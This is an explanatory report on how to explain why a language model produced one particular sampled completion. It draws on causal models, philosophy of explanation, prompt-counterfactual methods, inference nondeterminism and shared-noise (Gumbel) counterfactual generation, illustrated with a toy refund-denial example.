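# Explaining why a language model produced one particular sampled output

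## How a model draws a completion, and which parts are random

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a special symbol. The prompt is the text someone gives the model, and the completion is the tokens the model generates after it. A run is one actual generation, from prompt to last token. Most models pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can give a different completion every time.

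Suppose a shop's customer-service assistant, built on a language model, denies somebody a refund, and the customer asks why. A statistic about how the model usually treats such requests describes many runs, but the customer is asking about one, and another run on the same prompt might have granted the refund. An explanation of the single case has to name what caused the denial on that occasion, whether it was something in the prompt, an earlier sentence of the completion or a random draw. Philosophers call such a factor an actual cause, but they disagree about what makes something one. Researchers who study language models have built tools for tracing outputs to their sources. Judging whether those tools find actual causes requires knowing how a model produces a completion.

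### One generation step

In an example from Raschka's (2026) teaching slides, the software turns the context "The capital of Germany is" into five token numbers: 785, 6722, 315, 9856 and 374. The model outputs token 19846, "Berlin". The software appends it, and the six tokens are the context for the next step.

In between, the network converts each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, which mix in information from the tokens before. The intermediate numbers are the network's activations. At the end comes one score for every token in the vocabulary, the logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

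P(token i | context) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the distribution sharper or flatter. Halving T squares the ratio between any two probabilities, so a token 1.7 times as likely as another becomes about three times as likely. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. Greedy decoding is the limiting case, which always picks the most probable token and involves no randomness. *Beyond Tokens*, a survey by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), reports that greedy decoding is still widely used.

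Many systems then cut off the unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, sets the rest to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. An appendix to *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) gives an example. At T = 1 and p = 0.75, four candidates remain: "fox" with probability 0.418, "dog" with 0.241, "cube" with 0.179, and the Chinese word for "fox" with 0.162. The next word therefore has about a one-in-six chance of being Chinese. Lowering p to 0.7 removes the Chinese word and raises the other three probabilities to 0.499, 0.287 and 0.213.

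The software then draws one of the surviving tokens at random. A simple sampler divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each token and as long as that token's probability, and returns the token whose segment contains a random number. With the three English words in that order, a draw of 0.6 returns "dog". The software appends "dog" to the context and repeats the whole computation until a draw returns the special token that ends the text or the completion reaches its maximum length. Engineers call this loop autoregressive generation because each output becomes part of the next input.

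One reason to draw at random is that searching for high-probability text can produce repetition. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019), which introduced top-p, compared ways of generating text with GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model. Searching for a high-probability continuation of a story about unicorns in the Andes produced text that kept repeating the name of a Mexican university, while drawing from the full distribution produced gibberish about Bolivian cattle. The paper attributed the gibberish to the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together are drawn too often. Removing the tail and drawing from the remaining tokens largely avoided both problems.

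The same paper reports that the more often a phrase has already occurred in the text, the more probable the model makes its next occurrence. A token chosen by chance becomes part of the context and can change the probabilities of everything that follows.

The probability of a whole completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on all the text before it. This product shrinks quickly as the completion gets longer. Ten tokens with probability 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 0.35, and a page of unsurprising prose has one close to zero. A completion's low probability is therefore very weak evidence that anything unusual happened.

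### The fixed part and the random part

Everything up to the final list of probabilities is deterministic. The same context, network and settings give the same probabilities, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Temperature and top-p are deterministic too. A high temperature reshapes the distribution by a fixed rule before the draw, although people often describe it as adding randomness.

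*Heads or Tails* (Simmons, 2025) treats the random number as an input to the sampler. The sampler is then a deterministic function of a list of probabilities and a number between 0 and 1, so the same pair always gives the same token. The random numbers used in a run are called the sampler noise. Together with the prompt, they determine the completion.

Outsiders rarely see the noise, and with some commercial models they can no longer control the sampling settings. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 return an error if a request sets temperature or top-p to anything but the default. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, fixes top-p at 0.95 for Kimi K2.6 and doesn't let users change the temperature. Claude Fable 5 never returns its raw chain of thought, the reasoning text it generates before the answer, so a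 user trying to explain one of its answers is missing part of the completion.

The noise used in sampling can come from a watermarking scheme instead of a plain random number generator. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Usually, a random number decides between them. In watermarked text, a secret key and the few preceding words help decide instead, which leaves a pattern that someone with the key can detect. *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on the research group blog BLOPIG, points out that the step from context to probabilities stays the same. But an earlier word can now influence the next one through the noise as well as through the probabilities, and an analysis that assumes independent noise misses the influence through the noise.

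### Features

Researchers can also look for causes inside the fixed part, among the activations. A single activation is seldom informative, so they look for features, which are directions or units in the activations that they take to represent one recognisable thing, such as a topic, a tone or an intention to refuse. In a distributed representation, each such thing is spread over many units, and each unit helps represent many things. Suppose a layer has just two units, and the pattern (1, 1) represents politeness and (1, −1) represents refusal. Activations of (3, 1) then contain politeness at strength 2 and refusal at strength 1, and working out either strength requires both units. Some evidence that directions matter comes from work, reviewed by Wang and colleagues, in which researchers shift the sentiment or style of the text by adding a vector to a model's activations during generation.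 Wang and colleagues also cite work that traced factual associations to localised computations, which the researchers could then edit directly. How widely a given piece of information is spread therefore has to be checked case by case.

### Structural causal models

To say which of these ingredients caused what, we need a notation for dependence. A structural causal model consists of outside inputs, whose values are given, and other variables, each with an equation that determines its value. The smallest useful one has two variables. Let H be 1 if someone is at home and 0 if not, and let L be 1 if the lights are on and 0 if not. H is an outside input, and the only equation is L = H.

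The lights example comes from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Causal Reasoning*, which uses it to distinguish inference from observation and inference from intervention. Someone who sees the lights on can infer that a person is at home, because L got its value in the normal way and so carries information about its cause. They can't infer this if they switched the lights on themselves, which is an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines intervening on a variable as overriding its equation while leaving all the other equations alone. Here, L = 1 replaces L = H, and H keeps whatever value it had.

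In the equation L = f(H, U), L is whether the lights are on, H is whether someone is at home, and U is everything else that affects the lights, such as a forgetful owner or a timer. The equation is deterministic, so all the chance comes from the distribution of H and U. Suppose someone is at home half the time, and the lights are on with probability 0.9 when someone is at home and 0.1 when nobody is. Observing that the lights are on raises the probability that someone is at home from 0.5 to 0.9, written P(H = 1 | L = 1) = 0.9. Switching the lights on leaves that probability at 0.5, written P(H = 1 | do(L = 1)) = 0.5, where "do" marks the intervention.

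A language model fits this mould almost without adjustment. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, write the generation loop as a structural causal model with three equations per step, which in words are:

- probabilities = network(text so far)
- token = sampler(probabilities, noise)
- new text = text so far + token

The outside inputs are the prompt and one independent noise variable for each step, and they determine everything else. Interventions are also easy to carry out, and editing a token is about as clean as they get. In one example, a model asked for its favourite colour answers "blue"; the experimenter replaces "blue" with "purple" and lets the later equations run on the changed text. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's gas grill example, by contrast, setting the flame independently of the gas supply might take a can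 of kerosene and a match.

### The refund example

A toy version of the refund case is small enough to work out by hand. Its numbers are invented rather than measured on a real model.

The context of the shop's assistant holds two items of interest. M is a note from the manager: "quote the policy first". R is a rule that refunds are possible only within 30 days. A customer asks for a refund, and the completion can open in one of three ways:

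- Q: it quotes the shop's policy.
- K: it counts the days since the purchase.
- N: it begins with something neutral, such as thanks for the message.

With M in the context, the completion opens with Q with probability 0.9 and otherwise with K. Without M it always opens with K. Without R there is no limit to count towards, so K is unavailable, and N takes its place wherever K would have come up. After the opening, the completion either denies the refund or does not. The probability of denial is 0.5 after Q, 0.8 after K and 0 after N. Multiplying through gives the probability of denial for each of the four possible contexts:

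| Context | Opening | Probability of denial |
|---|---|---|
| M and R | Q 0.9, K 0.1 | 0.45 + 0.08 = 0.53 |
| R only | K | 0.80 |
| M only | Q 0.9, N 0.1 | 0.45 + 0 = 0.45 |
| neither | N | 0 |

As a structural causal model, the example has four outside inputs: M, R, and two independent pieces of sampler noise, U₁ for the opening and U₂ for the verdict. The opening is a function of M, R and U₁, and the denial is a function of the opening and U₂. The causal graph has one arrow for each of these dependencies and no others. Because no arrow runs directly from M or R to the denial, the note and the rule can affect the verdict only through the opening.

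The graph shows which variables depend on which, while the equations also show how. Different samplers can use random noise to produce tokens with the same probabilities, yet produce different tokens from the same draw when the context changes. The probabilities alone therefore don't determine what the model would have written in a changed context with the same draws.

As with the lights, observing an opening and setting it by hand support different inferences. Anyone who reads a completion that opens with the policy can infer that the manager's note was in the context, because Q never occurs without it, but typing that opening in by hand reveals nothing about the note. One can also reason backwards from the verdict to the opening. Among runs with both M and R in the context that end in a denial, about 85 per cent opened with Q (0.45 out of 0.53), even though a denial is more likely after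 K.

The toy example is much simpler than a real model. It uses a single draw, U₁, to represent the dozens of draws needed to produce the opening sentence. A real network also computes every token from the entire context, so the 30-day rule could still affect the verdict after the opening was complete. The example leaves out the customer's message, the rest of the prompt and the network's weights because it holds them constant.

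In the actual run, the context contained both M and R. The first draw gave Q, and the assistant quoted the policy. The second draw had even odds of giving a denial, and it gave one.

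## Which event is to be explained, and against which alternative

The customer who asks why the assistant wrote its reply may want to know why it used that exact wording, why it denied the refund, or why it used the one word that determined that it would. These events differ enormously in probability, and a cause of one need not be a cause of another.

### The string, the denial and the decisive token

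Suppose the reply is 200 tokens long and the geometric mean of its token probabilities is 0.7. The joint probability of the string is then 0.7²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³¹, and no feasible number of reruns would reproduce it. This makes the string hard to explain, because removing the manager's note and rerunning the model with new random draws will produce a different string, but so would rerunning it with the note still there.

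Treating the whole string as the event to be explained also rules out some candidate causes. Counterfactual theories require a cause and its effect to be distinct, with neither a part of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates this with the name "Larry". Nobody could have written "Larry" without writing "rr", but writing "rr" did not cause the writing of "Larry". Likewise, the policy quotation at the start of the reply can't have caused the whole reply, because it is part of that reply, though it may well have caused the text that followed it.

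A vast number of possible strings contain the denial, and its probability is the sum of theirs. The denial can therefore have a probability of 0.53 even though each string's probability is close to zero. This report calls such a fact about a completion an output event. Choosing an output event means deciding which differences between completions to ignore. A curt refusal and an apologetic one count as the same event if the customer is complaining about the denial, but not if the complaint is about rudeness. The causes of the rudeness may also lie in a different part of the prompt from the causes of the denial.

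The smallest event to explain is a single token. Suppose the reply so far is "Having looked at your order, we are", and the model gives "unable" and "happy" a probability of 0.5 each. One draw then almost settles the verdict, as U₂ does in the toy example. A token is convenient to study because the network computes its probability exactly, without repeated sampling. But a reply that continues "unable to see any reason to refuse" grants the refund, and many denials never use the word "unable". An explanation of the token therefore explains the denial only to the extent that the two occur together.

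### Turning strings into output events

To treat a denial as a variable, we have to specify which strings count as denials. A classifier does this by assigning each completion a label or a score. The classifier can be a person, a list of keywords or another model. It adds one equation to the structural causal model: output event = classifier(completion).

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, present a method for explaining a score computed over many outputs. Older counterfactual explanations were designed for systems that make a fixed decision, such as refusing a loan, and they identify a small change to the input that would reverse it. With a language model, running the same prompt again might reverse the result, so the method runs each prompt many times, classifies the completions and combines the labels into one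 score, such as the share of toxic completions. An explanation is a set of words in the prompt whose masking brings the score below a chosen threshold, provided that masking only some of them would not.

The search first masks each word in turn with underscores and samples again. If masking one word is enough, that word becomes an explanation. The software then tries combinations of the remaining words, shortest first, until it has five explanations or 60 seconds have passed. In an illustration with GPT-2, the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" produced mostly negative stories and some positive ones over 100 runs. Without "horrible", the average sentiment rose above zero, but a good number of stories were still negative.

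Goethals and colleagues then tried the method on two small open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B. In one case study the models turned news headlines into articles, and a classifier labelled each article left, centre or right. A headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate led to right-leaning articles in 8 of 10 runs with each model. Masking "RFK" reduced this to 3 of 10 for LLaMA. For OLMo, masking "Trump" reduced it to 0, but masking the word "to" reduced it to 1. The word "to" probably carries no political slant. A gap in the headline probably changes what kind of text the model writes, in which case the drop comes from the masking itself and not from the loss of a particular word.

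Given new headlines rich in the 20 words that appeared disproportionately often in explanations, OLMo wrote right-leaning articles 49.8 per cent of the time, compared with 38.3 per cent for random headlines. Replacing those words with synonyms lowered the rate to 31.4 per cent. This is good evidence that the method finds wording that affects the articles' slant on average.

The other two case studies gave weaker support. Prompts built from five words taken from explanations of toxic output were toxic 3.0 per cent of the time, compared with 2.3 per cent for prompts built from any words in the most toxic prompts. With 100 samples in each group and standard deviations around 15 percentage points, this difference could easily be due to chance. The case study on negative stories used sentences instead of words. Paraphrasing the sentences the method picked lowered the average negativity from 0.39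 to 0.28, while paraphrasing randomly chosen sentences lowered it to 0.31.

If the score in the refund example is the rate of denial and the threshold is 0.5, the explanation is the 30-day rule, because removing it lowers the rate from 0.53 to 0.45, while removing the manager's note raises it to 0.80. If the threshold is 0.4, neither removal is enough, and the explanation becomes the rule and the note together, even though removing the note alone makes denials more common. Ten samples, the number used for the headlines, would be too few to establish any of this, because the standard error of each estimated rate would be about 0.16, twice the gap between 0.53 and 0.45.

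The method would also give the same answer for every run of the prompt, including one that opened by counting the days and one that granted the refund. It explains why this prompt yields denials more than half the time. This helps someone who wants to rewrite the prompt, but it doesn't explain the run that the customer is complaining about.

Goethals and colleagues make the important assumption that an adequate classifier exists. If 0.6 per cent of completions really are toxic, the rate they measured for OLMo, and a classifier flags 90 per cent of these but also 1 per cent of harmless ones, then about 65 per cent of the flagged completions are harmless, and in those cases there is no toxic output to explain.

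Errors of that kind fall evenly across prompts, but a classifier can also react to an article's topic instead of its slant. Masking a name can then change the label by changing the topic, which makes the name look like a cause of bias. Averaging over more runs doesn't help, because the error is the same each time. People can check for it more directly by reading a sample of completions from both the original and the masked prompts to see whether the label changed because the slant did.

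### This rather than that

Even when everyone agrees that the event is the denial, an explanation depends on which alternative the questioner has in mind. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, gives the example of his visit to Melbourne in 1979. He went there rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University invited him. His liking for good philosophy and plenty of trains also helped cause the trip, but it would equally have helped cause a trip to any of the other places. On his account, a contrastive question is a request for the part of the causal history that the alternative would not have shared.

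The customer might want to know why the assistant denied the refund rather than granting it, and the 30-day rule is a natural answer. Someone else might ask why it denied the refund rather than handing the case over to a human. The rule is less helpful here, since it could just as well have been among the causes of a handover. A better answer might be that the prompt doesn't mention handing cases over.

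Causes, like outcomes, need to be compared with an alternative. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer treats causation as a four-place relation, in which one thing rather than another causes one outcome rather than another. The probability of a denial was 0.5 when the model quoted the policy (Q), 0.8 when it counted the days (K), and 0 when it opened with something neutral (N). Quoting the policy therefore lowered the probability of a denial compared with counting the days, but raised it compared with a neutral opening. The claim that the quotation caused the denial is incomplete without a stated alternative.

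If the question is what difference the opening made in a run like the actual one, K is a better contrast than N. K is the only other opening that this prompt could have produced. With the rule in its context, the toy model never opens with N, so an experimenter would have to type N in. Compared with K, quoting the policy improved the customer's chances.

Hitchcock, in *The role of contrast in causal and explanatory claims*, observed that philosophers had for years studied contrast in causal claims largely separately from contrast in why-questions, and offered a single account of both within a probabilistic theory of causation. Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, later used structural causal models to model contrastive explanation for use in artificial intelligence.

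### What set off the denial and what shaped the model

The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. When a visitor presses a button and a doorbell rings, the press is the triggering cause. The electrician's wiring is the structuring cause, because it makes the button ring a bell rather than open the garage. In the refund case, the triggering causes are the prompt, the opening and the random draws. Training is a structuring cause, because it gave the network its weights, and with them the disposition to follow a quoted policy with a denial half the time.

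Both kinds of cause belong to what Lewis calls the causal history of an event, which for a car crash includes the bald tyre and the building of the road. Which causes explain the event depends on what it is compared with. Training cannot explain why the actual run differed from another run of the same model that granted the refund, because the two runs share it. But training may fully explain why the assistant differed from a competitor's model that would have granted the refund on the same prompt.

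Goethals and colleagues note that their search for triggers may find none if a model leans one way politically whatever the prompt contains. They take this as a sign that the leaning comes from the system rather than the wording of the prompt.

Training-data attribution is the attempt to find structuring causes. Its methods estimate how a model's behaviour would have differed if its developers had left out certain documents or given them more weight in training. Researchers can apply these methods to a single completion by estimating how much each document contributed to the completion's probability. But the imagined change would still alter the model, and so would apply to every run. The estimate would also be the same whichever random numbers had produced the completion. Attribution can help to explain why a model denies refunds half the time after quoting a policy, but not why it denied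 one particular request.

### Can anything explain a chance outcome?

After the policy quotation, the assistant was as likely to grant the refund as to deny it. People have long disputed whether outcomes like this have any explanation.

Carl Hempel, whose theory of explanation was dominant in the mid-twentieth century, thought that many chance events have no explanation. He held that an explanation of an event must give information from which one could have expected it, at least with reasonable certainty. Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, illustrates this view with a patient, Jones, who has infectious mononucleosis. If 99 per cent of cases involve swollen lymph glands, the illness explains Jones's swelling. But suppose that Jones has had the illness before without swelling, and that 90 per cent of such patients don't swell the second time either.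 If Jones's glands swell anyway, Hempel's theory can't explain it, because the swelling was improbable.

Richard Jeffrey objected that understanding a chance event means understanding the process that produced it, and that the explanation is the same whatever the outcome. Railton developed the objection with the example of a random wheel of fortune that has 99 red stops and one black one. Hempel's account, which explains only probable events, can explain why the wheel stopped on red but not why it stopped on black. The wheel had to stop somewhere, but the account can't explain why it stopped at one particular place, because each stop has a probability of only one in a hundred. Similarly, the assistant had to write some reply, but every particular reply of ordinary length is very improbable, so Hempel's account couldn't explain any of them.

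Jeffrey made an exception for outcomes so probable that one can treat them as certain, and accepted that an argument from high probability explains them. Railton saw no reason for the exception. If we explain an outcome by understanding the process that produced it, the size of the probability shouldn't matter.

His own example is a uranium-238 nucleus that emits an alpha particle. The mean life of such a nucleus is 6.5 billion years, so the chance that it decays in any given short interval is tiny. The explanation has several steps:

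1. Derive from quantum theory a law that gives every undisturbed nucleus of this type a certain probability of decaying in an interval of that length.
2. State that this was such a nucleus, undisturbed at the time.
3. Deduce that it had that probability of decaying.
4. Add, in parentheses, that it did decay.

The argument up to the third step is an ordinary deduction that does not depend on whether the probability is high or low. In the refund case, the network and its context take the place of the physical theory and the nucleus. They yield a probability of 0.5 for a denial after the policy quotation, and the last line states that the model produced the denial.

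One objection is that this explains why the denial had a probability of 0.5 but not why it happened. Railton replies that it explains why the decay improbably took place, which is how it did take place. There is no further fact about why it had to happen, because it didn't have to, and to insist on one is to demand "chances without chance". Another objection is that his model separates explanation from prediction. He answers that the explanation makes a strict prediction that the probability has the stated value, and is false if that value is wrong.

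He is also strict about which event an explanation covers. Of the alpha particles from uranium-238, 77 per cent have an energy of 4.18 MeV (million electronvolts) and the rest have 4.13 MeV. The general law of decay explains why a decay of some energy occurred, but not why a 4.18 MeV decay occurred, which has its own probability. Likewise, the probability of a denial can help explain why the model produced a denial, but not why it produced one in these exact words.

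Lewis accepts that chance events can be explained, since they have causal histories. But he argues that we cannot explain why one outcome occurred rather than another. Answering that contrastive question requires naming something in the actual history that would have been absent had the other outcome occurred. If the process is truly one of chance, everything up to the outcome would have been the same either way, so there is nothing to name, whatever the odds. On this view, one can explain why the assistant denied the refund, but not why it denied the refund rather than granting it.

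Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, calls this an untenable compromise: anyone who admits explanations of chance events has to admit contrastive ones too. His test for whether a factor X is relevant to "why E rather than A?" takes for granted that one of the two happened and checks whether X changes the probability of E:

P(E | X, B, E or A) ≠ P(E | B, E or A)

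B is the background information. In the refund example, B is the prompt and X is the policy quotation. The probability of a denial was 0.53 given the prompt alone and 0.5 given the prompt and the quotation. These probabilities differ, so the quotation is relevant to why the assistant denied the refund rather than granting it.

This looks odd, because the quotation made a denial slightly less likely. Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, objects that the test treats both outcomes alike. Whenever X changes the probability of E, it also changes the probability of A, here from 0.47 to 0.5, so the quotation would have been just as relevant to the opposite question if the refund had gone through. He proposes a stricter test, in which X must be a cause of both E and the absence of A, and E must be more probable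 than A given X. On this test, the fairness of a coin never explains why it landed heads rather than tails, though a bias towards heads can.

When a process has several steps, Sober's condition has the strange consequence that learning more about how an outcome came about can leave us with less of an explanation. The prompt as a whole meets the condition, because it raises the probability of denial from 0, with a prompt that contains neither the note nor the rule, to 0.53, which is higher than the alternative's 0.47. But once we add the true information that the reply opened by quoting the policy, the odds become even and the condition is no longer met.

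Much of the disagreement is over the principle that a factor which explains an outcome in one case can't explain an incompatible outcome in a similar case. Wesley Salmon, who sided with Jeffrey against Hempel, rejected the principle for chance processes. Ylikoski (2001), in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, defends it because without it "it was God's will" would be a fine explanation of everything. He therefore accepts that if both outcomes were possible, nothing explains why one occurred rather than the other, and he doesn't think we can still explain why it occurred by dropping the comparison.

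He argues that little is lost, because much else can still be explained. Suppose a coin with a 0.35 chance of landing heads lands heads. One can still explain why the chance was 0.35, and why the coin landed heads or tails rather than melting. In the refund case, one can explain why the chance of denial after the quotation was 0.5 rather than 0, and why the reply gave any verdict rather than a recipe. These questions are also more useful to a shop that wants fewer wrongful denials.

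Most of this dispute assumes that the outcome really is a matter of chance, which is doubtful for a language model. Railton excludes ordinary gambling devices from his account if, as many people believe, their results depend on small differences in how each spin or throw begins. A sampler's random numbers typically come from a deterministic algorithm that starts from a number called the seed. By his standard, the denial was not a chance event, and the 0.5 describes a spread of possible inputs to the sampler.

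Lewis's argument then no longer applies, because the two histories differ. In the actual run, the second random number fell in the part of the interval that the sampler assigns to a denial, and in the other run it would have fallen outside that part. This explains why the assistant denied the refund rather than granting it, although the explanation would probably not satisfy the customer, since it doesn't involve the shop or the policy. It is useful because anyone who has recorded the random numbers can hold them fixed, remove the manager's note from the prompt, and work out what the assistant would have written.

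## What the model would have written with the same random draws

Suppose we remove the manager's note from the prompt and ask whether the assistant would still have denied the refund. The answer depends on whether we keep the random draws from the actual run, which gives a shared-noise counterfactual, or sample new ones, which gives a fresh-draw counterfactual.

In the toy example, fresh draws and the same draws give different results. Without the note, the reply always opens by counting the days (K), after which a denial has probability 0.8. With fresh draws, the customer would therefore have had a one-in-five chance of a refund. If the sampler assigns denials the lower end of the interval from 0 to 1, the second random number in the actual run fell below 0.5 and gave a denial. That number is also below 0.8, so with the same draws the assistant would certainly have denied the refund again.

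At temperature zero, the model makes no random draws, so there are none to hold fixed. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for explanation methods, defines a counterfactual as the result of changing one concept, such as a job applicant's race, while all outside inputs stay fixed. It uses text generated at temperature zero, so this definition allows only one result. Researchers disagree about what to hold fixed when text is sampled.

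### Replaying the recorded run

The most literal approach is to run the same machinery again on the changed prompt. The algorithm that supplies the random numbers has an internal state. The seed sets the first state, and each call returns a number and moves the algorithm to its next state. Inverse-transform sampling, the method of dividing an interval into segments, then turns each number u into a token:

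token = the first token t in a fixed order for which p₁ + … + pₜ > u

The seed alone is not enough to replay the random draws after an edit. Chatzi and colleagues use the example of the model that gave "blue" as its favourite colour. To find out how the answer would have continued after "purple", the experimenter feeds the prompt and the edited answer back in and generates the rest. A generator restarted from the seed would use its first number for the first new token, but the original run used that number for the first token of the answer. Chatzi and colleagues therefore store the generator's state at every step and reuse the state for each position.

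Matching by position can give the verdict a different random number when the openings differ in length. In a real case, the original reply might spend 40 tokens quoting the policy before the verdict, while the alternative spends 15 counting the days. A number that originally picked a word of the quotation would then select the alternative's verdict, and the number that selected the original verdict would select some later word. The toy example avoids this only because it gives the verdict its own draw, U₂, whatever the length of the opening.

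The answer also depends on the order of tokens in the vocabulary, which has nothing to do with refunds. Suppose we remove the 30-day rule and keep the note. The reply now opens with the policy (Q) with probability 0.9 and with something neutral (N) with probability 0.1. If Q comes first in the order, it occupies the interval from 0 to 0.9 both before and after the change, so the actual opening is certain to survive. If the order is K, Q, N, then Q occupies the interval from 0.1 to 1 before the change and from 0 to 0.9 after it, so the opening survives with probability 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89.

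Watermarking complicates the replay further, because changing a word changes the random numbers used to sample later words. A literal replay has to rerun the watermarking scheme with its key, since reusing the old random numbers would simulate a different sampler.

### Rounding errors and busy servers

Even a complete record of the random numbers may not reproduce a run, because the probabilities can shift slightly. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the total. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives examples of the same effect in the 32-bit and 16-bit number formats that language models use.

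Other customers' requests can change the order in which a server adds numbers. Servers process requests in batches, and *LLM-42* (2026) describes how kernels, the low-level programs that run on a graphics processor, split up their additions differently for different batch sizes. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different logits at busy and quiet times. This usually has no visible effect, but *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the text can then diverge.

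The best-known measurement comes from Horace He and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. According to *The Unseen Variable*, they generated 1,000 completions of one prompt at temperature zero with Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and got 80 different texts. When they used kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 were identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that this change raised the running time of one test from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, built a deterministic mode on this work.

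People had often blamed differences between repeated runs on processor cores that finish in an unpredictable order. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes the group's reply that a pass through a language model usually contains none of the operations that would cause this, and that varying load is the main cause. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) summarizes the group's argument that the computation can be deterministic for a given batch, but that the user can't control which batch a request lands in. However, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites experiments in which repeated runs differed even with one request at a time, and attributes this partly to kernels whose order of operations depends on scheduling. Each account may be right, but about different software. Even matching text doesn't prove that a replay was exact, because token probabilities can vary between runs that produce the same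 words (*Reproducible by Seed?*, 2026).

With sampling, a token changes when the random number is so close to the edge of a segment that rounding moves the edge past it. If this happens to one token in 10,000, a completion of 1,000 tokens has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one changed token. Someone who removed the note and got a different reply could not tell whether the note or the rounding caused the difference.

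A log that supports replay therefore needs to contain:

- every token of the prompt, including any hidden instructions, and of the completion
- the exact version of the model, its number format, the temperature and the top-p setting
- the sampling algorithm, the order of the vocabulary if the algorithm depends on it, and any watermarking key
- the generator's state at each token
- the hardware, the kernels and the batch, unless the server's kernels give the same result for every batch

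The obvious first check is to replay the unchanged prompt. *DiFR* (2025) offers a way to grade the result, although it was designed to verify that a provider runs the model it advertises. Provider and verifier use the same seed, so any disagreement must come from the logits. The method measures how far the provider's token was from being the verifier's choice. Rounding would produce a small gap, while a large one suggests a different model or different settings.

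### Gumbel noise

Chatzi and colleagues replace the usual sampler with one whose answers do not depend on the order of the vocabulary. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, independently arrived at the same construction. Each token t receives its own random number uₜ between 0 and 1, and the sampler computes:

gₜ = −log(−log uₜ)

token = the t with the highest value of log pₜ + gₜ

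The gₜ follow a bell-like but lopsided distribution named after the statistician Emil Gumbel, in which P(gₜ < x) = exp(−exp(−x)). This choice makes each token win with exactly its own probability. For token t to win with a score of x, all the others must score less than x. Multiplying the probabilities of these events and integrating over x gives

P(t wins) = ∫ pₜ e⁻ˣ exp(−e⁻ˣ) dx = pₜ

where the exponent contains the sum of all the token probabilities, which is 1. From the outside, the sampler is indistinguishable from one that uses segments.

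Suppose the shop adds a line to the prompt asking for leniency. The reply still opens with the policy, but a denial now follows with probability 0.2 instead of 0.5. In the actual run the two verdicts were equally probable, so the denial won because its noise was higher than the grant's. After the change, it wins only if its noise is higher by more than log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The probability of a lead that large is 0.2, and the probability of any lead is 0.5. Since the denial did lead in the actual run, it stays the verdict under the same noise with probability 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, compared with 0.2 under fresh draws.

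The two figures agree when averaged over all runs. In half of the runs the original verdict is a denial, and it stays a denial after the change with probability 0.4. In the other half it is a grant, and a change that makes grants more probable never turns a grant into a denial. The denial rate after the change is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.2. Using the same random draws affects only what we conclude about an individual run.

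The Gumbel sampler has counterfactual stability. If the text changes but the random draws stay the same, a different token can replace the original one only if its probability has risen relative to the original token's. In Chatzi and colleagues' example, the sampler picks A when A has probability 0.6 and B has 0.4. If a change to the text raises A to 0.7 and lowers B to 0.3, the sampler must pick A again.

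Sampling with segments can break this rule when there are three or more tokens. Suppose tokens A, B and C, in that order, have probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, so a draw of 0.2 selects B. If a change raises A to 0.25 and B to 0.6, the same draw selects A, even though B's probability tripled and A's grew only 2.5-fold. Top-p and top-k sampling (which keeps only the k most probable tokens) can break the rule for the Gumbel sampler too, because a token whose probability has risen may still fall below the cut-off if other tokens rise more.

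Chatzi and colleagues tested the Gumbel sampler on two open models, Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B, with 2,000 questions that users had put to chatbots. They made two edited versions of each answer, one with a token replaced in the first half and one with a token replaced in the second half, and regenerated the text after the replaced token. Across the resulting 4,000 texts, shared noise gave continuations closer to the original than fresh noise did, for both models and at every temperature they tried. Inverse-transform sampling with shared noise gave continuations less similar to the original than the Gumbel sampler did, but still closer than fresh noise did. Shared noise also gave closer continuations with top-p and top-k sampling, even though the guarantee does not hold for those methods.

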